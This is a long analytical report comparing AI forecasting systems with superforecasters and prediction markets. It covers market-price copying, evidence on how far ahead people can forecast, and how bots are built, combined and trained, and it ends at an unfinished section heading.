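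In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that four Google DeepMind models had been above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but that three dropped below them as more questions resolved. Good Judgment attributed the early lead to noise. Weaker long-range forecasting could produce the same pattern, because the later results include forecasts for more distant dates. Scores by lead time would help distinguish the two explanations.

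### Did AI systems copy the market?

On market questions, the institute shows systems in its main competition the platform's price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions and typically differed from it by half a percentage point. The correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994. Because market prices are usually accurate, a system can score well by copying them.

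Dominus calculated that in August 2026, a forecaster who copied every price shown to participants would have earned an index of 70.9, and one who copied the newer prices on the due date would have earned 72.3. Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or lower. The institute's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is less than they would have scored by copying it.

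Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, so copying market prices alone cannot explain either result. In April, the best AI system scored 75.8, slightly less than the 76.3 it would have scored that month by copying the due-date price. Better copying therefore cannot fully explain AI's improvement between April and August, although Cassi may still have started from the market price and adjusted it. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

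Dominus also ran a stricter test on 527 entries, including many that were not on the leaderboard. After a correction for lucky results across so many tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Dominus overstates this finding by saying that the 442 lost to the price they were given. The test used the due-date price, which was more accurate (Brier score 0.077) than the older price in the prompt (0.084). That is a harsh standard for a model with no internet access, though a reasonable one for a bot that can look up the newer price.

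Without that correction, the p-values for beating the market are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that these two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. The argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the institute's benchmark since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it was already leading on some of the same questions, so part of its score is probably luck. Its Brier score was also only 0.005 better than the superforecasters', and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference.

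*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much the log score improves when a forecast is combined with the market price. Over 25 rounds, leading models improved it by about 0.001, or 0.1 points on the scale Metaculus uses for peer scores. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, or 9 points, in the only round with human forecasts. Most of the models were general-purpose and used standard prompts. Outside entries with research tools seemed to add somewhat more, but the researchers considered that evidence fragile. The study therefore supports the charge of copying more strongly against ordinary models than against systems like Cassi's.

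Good Judgment cited a similar result from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, it relied heavily on market-based estimates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test has few independent outcomes.

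The institute had disclosed the copying months before its critics raised it, and it keeps a separate leaderboard for models that don't see prices. It told Dominus that the due-date price was the right comparison for systems with tools, and that it planned to retire the separate leaderboard. Retiring it would remove an easy way to see how models do without a price to copy. Dominus's proposal to mark the score earned by copying the price on the main leaderboard would partly make up for this, because readers could see which entries did better than the market.

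### Are the human forecasts too old?

In July, Good Judgment's main objection was that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in July 2024. The institute agrees that the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered, so the institute could compare them only through other models that had answered some of each group's questions.

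The age of the superforecasters' forecasts could bias the result in either direction. On market questions, the adjustment assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If market prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because bots now trade, the superforecasters had an easier task and their score overstates their skill. If superforecasters have improved, perhaps by using AI, their old score understates their current skill. Dominus also checked whether the human round had an unusual mix of near-certain and uncertain questions, but correcting for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

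Good Judgment's criticism that the study did not measure superforecasters at their best is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in the result. About eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 and lets them update as news arrives. Its complaint that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, with little updating, is only partly right, because the round included a group stage.

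A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a group of people favors the group. This objection was reasonable for GPT-4.5's results, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

In its April article, Good Judgment noted that developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can prepare for them, whereas the questions were new to the superforecasters in 2024. It also said that the questions resolved so far mostly had the shortest lead times. The second limitation matters more for comparing short-range and long-range skill, and a new set of human forecasts cannot quickly remove it.

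The institute planned a new superforecaster round and updated dataset questions for fall 2026. In October, Harford reported that the institute was still collecting the human forecasts. With the current lead times, forecasts made in November would allow a comparison at 7 and 30 days by the end of the year, at 180 days in May 2027 and at one year in November 2027. The first three-year results will come in July 2027, before those one-year results, but they will compare the superforecasters of 2024 with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

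## How far ahead can skilled people forecast?

Skilled people have forecast many kinds of political events well at lead times of up to about a year. There is much less evidence for longer lead times. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made 25 years ahead and found clear skill on one subject and little on another. The claimed lead of top human forecasters over bots on long-range questions means little where a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change, does just as well.

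### Up to a year ahead

The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Each year it named the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). About 70% of superforecasters kept the title the following year. By luck alone, only about 2% would have kept it, though by then the superforecasters also had the advantage of working in teams.

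Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes an unpublished chart from the project that shows how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that didn't at different lead times. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better. The superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. The gap between the most skilled human forecasters and the rest therefore grew with lead time, at least up to a year.

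The chart depends heavily on which questions IARPA asked. In a forum discussion of Muehlhauser's review, *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a former prediction-market trader pointed out that accuracy would be high at every lead time for questions about whether the sun will still exist, and low at every lead time for questions about coin tosses. Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so the results at 375 days come from a smaller set of questions that may not be typical.

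### One to five years ahead

Tetlock's earlier project, described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), ran for almost 20 years and collected about 28,000 predictions from experts. Collins, in a piece of the same name, explains that the experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

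The average expert's forecasts were slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Formal statistical models did better than any group of people. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields.

Harford wrote of the book that specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". That is a fair description of the average expert, but some reviewers went further. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects both the reading that experts were no better than chimps and the reading that forecasting beyond five years is futile. The book's "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead, and only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. In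 a later book, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the original scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected from such statements.

A more recent test covers up to about three years. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved.

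The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public, however, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, comparable to the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

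Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows how likely they thought it was that AI systems would achieve results that they later did achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Subject experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
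| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' probabilities were typically almost three times as high as the superforecasters', which would be a lead of about 104 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. Expecting faster progress helped the experts on AI, but it made them less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice as high as the superforecasters'.

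### Up to 25 years ahead

In a side project, Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years away. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. In 1997 they also forecast secessions and border changes in 40 cases. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly enough to give people a reasonable chance of success. Nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years in advance, and saying that Iceland was unlikely to build a bomb would take no skill.

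The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only probabilities that were multiples of 10%. Once the last outcomes were known in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with two simple benchmarks. One gave every case a probability of zero, and the other gave every case the actual base rate for the period, which nobody could have known when the forecasts were made.

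| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Correct base rate | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

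On nuclear weapons, the specialists' 25-year Brier score was half the base-rate benchmark's. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

Specialists were no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes. Both groups' Brier scores were about a third lower than the base-rate benchmark's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years. How far ahead people can forecast therefore depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb follows from well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable principles for predicting when borders will change.

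The nuclear result depends on only three changes of status, by India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. The specialists' forecasts suggest that many of them shared this view. That is impressive, but it shows good knowledge of two regions more than a general ability to forecast 25 years ahead.

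Different events could also have reversed part of the result. In 1997, the nuclear specialists, on average, gave a 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened. If one had happened in those ten years, their average Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

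Experts have sometimes overestimated the risks in their own field. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a project in which Gary Ackerman asked futurists and biosecurity experts about biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The upper ends of their estimates added up to 5.4 attacks, but apparently only one took place. If the expected number had been 5.4 and the attacks were independent, the chance of one or none would have been about 3%, so the upper estimates were probably too high. The lower estimates could still have been right.

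### Beating other people and beating a simple rule

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual participants easily beat the public but did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat extending the trend. In the border forecasts, specialists did not beat other people, but both groups beat the base rate.

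A forecaster can beat other people without beating a simple rule. Suppose that one of 20 unlikely events happens. Ana gives each event a 10% chance and Ben gives each a 20% chance. Ana's Brier score is (19 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 20 = 0.05, and Ben's is 0.07. Lower scores are better, so Ana beats Ben, but the rule of giving every event 0% would also score 0.05.

The scoring method affects how strong the no-change rule looks. For log scores, Tetlock and colleagues counted each 0% as 1% to avoid infinite losses. With that adjustment, Ana would beat the rule by about 2.5 points per question. On Brier scores, the rule is hard to beat when most questions are about rare events, even though it never predicts a disaster.

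A report that people lead bots on long-range questions should also show how both compare with a benchmark, such as a trend line. If both had done worse than the trend line, a planner would have been better off using it.

### Why is the record so thin?

Muehlhauser wrote his review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for past forecasting exercises that researchers had checked, and he commissioned a new study, but he concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

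Vague wording makes some long-range forecasts hard to judge. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 gave no threshold for reliability. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 was much easier to judge. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check decades later. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

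Most of the old forecasts also came without probabilities. Getting half of their predictions right is a good result for forecasters who were 50% sure of each one, but a bad result for forecasters who were 90% sure. Muehlhauser also found few useful benchmarks and often no sign that anyone had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful.

These problems make the published success rates hard to interpret. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite a study in which about 38% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. They also cite a study in which about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000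 were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. In percentage points, this gap between fields was at least as large as the first study's gap between lead times.

Kott and Perconti had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and rated the forecasts' overall accuracy as high. But they left out statements too vague to judge, and they treated claims that a technology might be possible if research went well as claims that it would exist. They also had no forecasts from a comparison group, so readers can't tell how many of the 81 an ordinary officer would have got right.

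Tetlock's 25-year forecasts avoided several of these problems because they had probabilities, benchmarks and fairly clear questions. In March 2023, Muehlhauser added a note about them to his review. Holden Karnofsky gave a more optimistic answer in a 2022 essay, which the reference page *Long-range forecasting* lists as "The track record of futurists seems … fine". Some commenters on the review thought the question was too broad and wanted researchers to find out which subjects are predictable, how far ahead, and by whom.

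The long wait to score long-range forecasts is harder to fix. The next group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030, and Tetlock's 100-year forecasts of nuclear war can't be fully scored until 2097. The record is also smaller than it looks because some outcomes are related. All four AI results in the tournament depended on how fast language models improved, so they were closer to one surprise than to four.

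In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. These short-range results therefore did not help the institute decide whose long-range forecasts to believe.

### How large a human lead could this record reveal?

None of these studies included AI forecasters, so they can't show directly that people are ahead. But they give some idea of how large a human lead could be, and how large it would have to be for a similar study to detect it.

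An AI system that forecast the correct base rate for every case would have had a Brier score only 0.02 worse than people's on border changes 25 years ahead, and 0.05 worse than the specialists' on nuclear weapons. A real system could do worse than this because it would have to estimate the base rate without hindsight, but it could also do better by giving different countries different probabilities.

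The nuclear forecasts also show how hard a smaller lead would be to detect. Across all lead times, the specialists' Brier scores averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters' averaged 0.057. Tetlock and colleagues' test of that 0.023 difference implies a standard error of about 0.005, but it treats 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and lead time as independent. They are not fully independent, because a country that tested a bomb within ten years also counted as a change at 25 years. If the three lead times for each country gave no more information than one, the standard error would be √3 times as large, or about 0.009.

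A study of this size would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in Brier score only if that difference were at least about 0.025. That is slightly more than the specialists' lead over the other forecasters, whose Brier score was about two-thirds higher. The true minimum is probably larger, because 19 of the 23 candidates appeared in both 1988 and 1997.

At 25 years, the specialists' average log score was 0.09 better, which is 9 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The Pro team led the bot team by less than 2 points in both 2026 seasons. If people's lead over AI at 25 years were equally small, a study like Tetlock's would almost certainly miss it.

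## What do language-model forecasters do well?

Language-model forecasters can research a question quickly and widely, and in most tests this research improves their forecasts. Combining different models and training them on questions with known answers have also raised scores. The evidence for other strengths, such as careful use of base rates, comes mostly from developers' own reports. Compared with prediction markets, models have done best long before an event and worst just before it, so their strengths don't all favor short-range questions.

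### How does a leading bot answer a question?

Mantic's bot has been near the top of the Cup since summer 2025. In March 2026 the company gave its own outline of the bot's design in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, using the question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" as an example.

The bot first uses search agents, which are language models with search tools, to research topics such as the military buildup in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the state of Venezuela's economy. It then condenses their findings into a prompt for another model, which makes the forecast.

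That model describes several scenarios that could lead to an attack, gives each a weight, and estimates when the attack would come in each. The bot combines these to calculate the chance of an attack before the deadline, so the model doesn't choose that probability directly. Here is an invented example with 60 days left and a constant daily risk within each scenario.

| Scenario | Weight | Time until an attack is as likely as not | Chance within 60 days |
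|---|---|---|---|
| The military escalation continues | 30% | 60 days | 50% |
| A long pressure campaign | 30% | 1 year | 10.8% |
| Tensions ease | 40% | 20 years | 0.6% |

The forecast is 0.30 × 50% + 0.30 × 10.8% + 0.40 × 0.6%, or about 18%. The same scenarios give 11% for a deadline in 30 days and 46% for one in a year. This method keeps the answers consistent, whereas a model that guessed each one separately might give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one.

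Other bots add steps that aren't in Mantic's outline. Some calculate a base rate, which for Venezuela might be the share of comparable American military buildups that ended in an attack. Many draft several forecasts and combine them. Nostreambot, an open-source program by Jan Flatley-Feldman that finished 11th in the spring 2026 bot tournament, asks several leading models for a forecast and takes the median, according to Metaculus.

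Some bots then correct the combined forecast. A common method is Platt scaling, which uses past results to find two numbers, *a* and *b*, and turns each probability *p* into a new one, *p*′:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.3, a forecast of 80% becomes 86%. A value of *b* below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which helps an overconfident bot. A negative *a* lowers every forecast, which helps a bot whose forecasts are too high overall. Metaculus tested the method on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. The method improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

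### How much does research help?

Language-model forecasters can read a lot of material quickly. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system about the common cold, it used three subagents and cited 212 sources within five minutes. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that for one Cup question its agent interpreted election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Neither example includes a score, so they don't show whether the reading improved the forecasts.

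The strongest test result comes from AIA Forecaster, another research bot. *Automated Oracle* reports that its Brier score on live prediction markets was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Using only what it had learned in training, the model did worse than someone who always said 50%. The test covered only 64 markets in August 2025, but the difference is large.

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, with and without web search. They hid the market prices from the models and took forecasts at five points in each market's life. Search improved every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

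Claude Opus 4.5 did best relative to the market when it made four to seven searches, and worse when it made 13 or more. This doesn't show that the extra searches made its forecasts worse, because the model may have searched more when the question was hard.

The choice of search service seems to matter little. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research setups. The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 points per question and the one with AskNews averaged 3.23, but the confidence intervals were several points wide. An earlier Metaculus analysis of three seasons also found that no service had a consistent advantage.

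The AskNews bot wasn't clearly better than the bot that did no research. This seems to conflict with AIA Forecaster's result, but there are at least two possible explanations. Metaculus's prompt includes background on the question, so even a bot without search gets some information about recent events. Metaculus's bots also generally search once, while AIA Forecaster can read the results and search again. In a separate test of AIA Forecaster, repeated searching beat a single round.

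Search also gives a model a chance to correct false memories. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked models about 100 events from before their training data ended. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to remember events in every category, but almost all of their memories about weather and politics were wrong. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. In *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, one bot maker considers invented facts a greater weakness than poor reasoning.

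Yang and colleagues found a different weakness when they had a language model grade forecasts on a five-point scale. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 3.66 for extracting evidence from their sources, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining that evidence, while Gemini scored 3.19. Human graders gave similar ratings on a sample of the forecasts. Among models that can find the relevant facts, much of the difference may therefore come from how well they weigh those facts.

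### What do the most successful bot makers do?

Metaculus surveys the people who build bots for its tournaments and measures how closely the features they report correlate with better scores. Several features that looked important in fall 2025 looked much less important in spring 2026.

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on extreme forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
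| More research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Explicit base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| More development time | +0.08 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | – | +0.42 |
| Checking similar questions or markets | – | +0.34 |
| Web scraping | – | +0.33 |
| Combining several forecasts | – | −0.19 |

De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is its ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. The best evidence for this was that, in the fall, 40% of the top 15 prize winners calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half of prize winners. The spring survey did not support this view.

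The spring survey doesn't show that base rates are useless, though. It included only 42 bots with enough forecasts, and in a group that small a correlation has to exceed about 0.30 to be statistically significant, even if it is the only one tested. Metaculus tested 33 features, so one or two should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Four did, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

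The surveys also don't measure how well a developer used a method. A bot that looks up the wrong base rate counts the same as a bot that finds the right one. Only prize winners had to respond, so they made up 62% of the spring respondents, compared with 28% of all participating developers.

Limits on extreme forecasts make sense even though their correlation disappeared. Some bots have mistaken open questions for settled ones and given nearly certain answers. Suppose a bot replaces every 99.9% forecast with 97%. It loses about 3 points each time the event happens and saves 340 points each time it doesn't. The limit therefore raises the bot's score if more than about 0.9% of those forecasts are wrong, and lowers it if fewer are.

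Reliability can matter as much as any forecasting method. Flatley-Feldman found that nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

Clever prompts have a weaker record. Metaculus used an automated process to improve GPT-4.1's prompt, testing each version against the Community Prediction. The new prompt did better than the original in those tests but worse in the fall 2025 tournament, where it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their descriptions also did poorly in both rounds of these experiments.

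There is better evidence that a good scaffold, taken as a whole, helps. In fall 2025, the top five specialized bots beat the comparable simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus based its nine-month estimate of a scaffold's value on this result. Choosing the five most successful bots probably exaggerates the difference.

### Why combine different models?

How much a bot gains from averaging depends on how far the forecasts share the same errors. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two forecasts' errors is *r*. The average squared error of their mean, as a share of one forecast's, is

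*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

Averaging five forecasts removes only 16% of the squared error if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but 56% if the correlation is 0.3. Five runs of one model on the same news articles are likely to share many errors, so a bot should gain more by using models that disagree for good reasons.

Mantic's experiments fit this explanation. Its best combination of five forecasts had two from a model that Mantic had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was the hardest to replace because it was accurate and its forecasts often differed from the others. Gemini and GPT-5 gave similar forecasts, so removing either one made the combination only slightly less accurate. Mantic appears to have chosen the combination using the same questions it reported the score on, which would make the gain look larger than it would be on new questions.

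Lee and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Overall, their best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 6.8% worse than the market's. Averaging its forecasts with Kimi K2.5's reduced the gap to 4.1%, and no pair of models beat the market.

The evidence that running the same model several times helps is mostly anecdotal. Several developers told Metaculus that they had cut the number of runs to save money and regretted it. Asking one model to play several experts brought little or no improvement in two small Metaculus experiments. In the fall 2025 survey, 86% of winners combined forecasts in some way. The negative correlation in the spring is weak evidence against the practice, because the bots also differed in their models and research.

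### Can models learn from past questions?

A developer who trained a model on real future events would have to wait weeks or longer for each result. *OpenForecaster* explains that developers can avoid the wait by using events that happened after the model's existing training data ends. Developers already know how these events turned out, but the model has not been trained on the outcomes.

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 such questions. It used reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The model reasons through each question eight times and gives a probability each time. The program grades each attempt by its Brier score and adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely.

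Training on a single question can reward the worse forecast. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 20% in one attempt and 40% in another. If the event happens, the training rewards the 40% forecast, which has a squared error of 0.36 instead of 0.64. If it doesn't happen, the 20% forecast does better, with 0.04 instead of 0.16. Over many such events, the 20% forecasts have an average error of 0.16 and the 40% forecasts 0.20, so the model's forecasts gradually move toward the right probability, but this takes thousands of questions.

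Mantic tested the model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025. It graded the forecasts by the baseline score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for complete confidence in the right answer. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The gain equals about 5 points per question on the head-to-head scale.

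Research made a bigger difference than training. Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, training raised the model's score by only about 3 points, and it never reached the untrained model's score with those tools. Training also doesn't explain Mantic's 2025 Cup placings, because the bot used standard models then.

The training data may have revealed answers to some test questions. The training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the test questions and several months afterwards. Research on a training question from the fall could have mentioned a spring event that settled a test question. The result would be more convincing if Mantic had trained only on questions from before the test period or tested the model in a live tournament.

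Other projects have improved models in this way. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. The trained model matched or beat OpenAI's o1, the model in the bot that placed 25th in an early Cup, and was much better calibrated. In *Curating the Future*, researchers generated questions from daily news. Their models improved when trained on a carefully selected set of these questions but got worse when trained on all of them.

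### Are models strongest just before an event?

The September report said that bots did best on short-term questions. Two studies that compare models with prediction markets point the other way.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, collects forecasts on Kalshi markets at several lead times. It schedules each forecast halfway between the previous one and the closing time, so a market with 16 days left gets forecasts 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before closing. At each point, every model receives the same news sources and the latest prices. Some leading models were more accurate than the market far in advance, but the market was more accurate near the end because its price reflected breaking news faster.

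The researchers left forecasts made in the last three hours out of their main results because these depended more on access to live information than on reasoning. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

Prophet Arena probably understates how quickly the best bots respond to news. The models all relied on one search system, which used GPT-4o, and a better system might have found the news sooner. Sports made up 76% of the events, and people can trade on a match while watching it. Models also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the market. A model with a forecast of 93% when the market is at 99% loses about 6 points on the head-to-head scale each time the event happens. This matters more near the end, when many outcomes are almost certain.

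Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider range of subjects and with models that did their own searches. Their skill score compares a model's Brier score with the market's:

skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive skill score means that the model was more accurate.

| Share of the market's life that had passed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models ahead of the market (of 10) |
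|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.085 | 4 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.095 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.344 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.595 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.960 | 0 |

The formula exaggerates the decline. Suppose a model's Brier score is always 0.04 worse than the market's. When the market scores 0.20, the model's skill score is −0.20, but when the market improves to 0.05, the skill score falls to −0.80. The study also has no confidence intervals. Still, four models went from beating the market to trailing it, which the formula alone can't explain.

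Both studies compare models with a market price, which may be much harder to beat near the end, after many traders have contributed information. A person in the Cup who checks the news once a week doesn't improve in the same way. Bots could therefore gain on people as an event approaches while falling behind the market, so these studies don't disprove the September claim.

Research should be a bot's most valuable strength when the event is near. In Lee and colleagues' test, search changed models' skill scores by −0.08 to +0.21 at the start of a market and raised them by 0.73 to 1.71 near the end, though the formula exaggerates this contrast too. In the Ethiopian election, for example, a bot that can read Amharic needs very little judgment once the election board has published the results. Months earlier, no document contains the answer, and the forecast depends on base rates and on how the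 bot weighs scenarios. Checking frequently also helps more when an official source could settle the question any day.

### Questions with plenty of data and questions with little

In 2025, Warren Hatch, the chief executive of Good Judgment, said he expected AI to excel at questions with plenty of data, such as the monthly inflation rate, and people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and the forecast needs more judgment. His company sells human forecasts, so he has a stake in the answer, but the distinction is plausible. Inflation has decades of monthly figures, and a program can calculate how far past forecasts missed, whereas a particular war or treaty has few close precedents.

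Lee and colleagues' results partly support him. Search improved the average skill score by 0.96 on questions about the economy and 0.39 on sports, but lowered it by 0.08 on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, scoring −0.005, but search lowered its score to −0.484. However, each category had only 30 markets, and Yang and colleagues found that news sources were especially useful for politics.

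Having plenty of data isn't enough to beat an opponent who has the same data. All ten models did worse than the market on questions about financial markets, where prices and statistics are abundant. Preseen's win in Market Pulse, a finance contest, shows that a bot can beat human forecasters on such questions, but that is easier than beating the price set by traders.

Developers' trading profits don't show that their forecasters are more accurate than the market, because a less accurate forecaster can also make money. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example in which an event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50% and the forecaster predicts 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. But a contract that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens is worth 60 cents on average,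 so the forecaster makes money on average by buying it. In Prophet Arena, by contrast, GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market, but a simple betting strategy based on its forecasts lost money, returning only about 94 cents for every dollar bet.

Hatch's distinction differs from the one between short-range and long-range questions. A short-range question, such as whether a government will fall next week, can have very little useful data, while a long-range forecast, such as a country's population in ten years, can draw on detailed records of births, deaths and ages.

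## Why might language-model forecasters lose ground on distant questions?

The 2024 ForecastBench round gave weak signs that some models fell further behind superforecasters on questions 90 and 180 days out, and nobody can yet compare the two groups on questions several years out. There are plausible reasons for models to do worse on distant questions, but these explain a human lead only if they hurt models' forecasts more than people's.

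### Few distant outcomes to learn from

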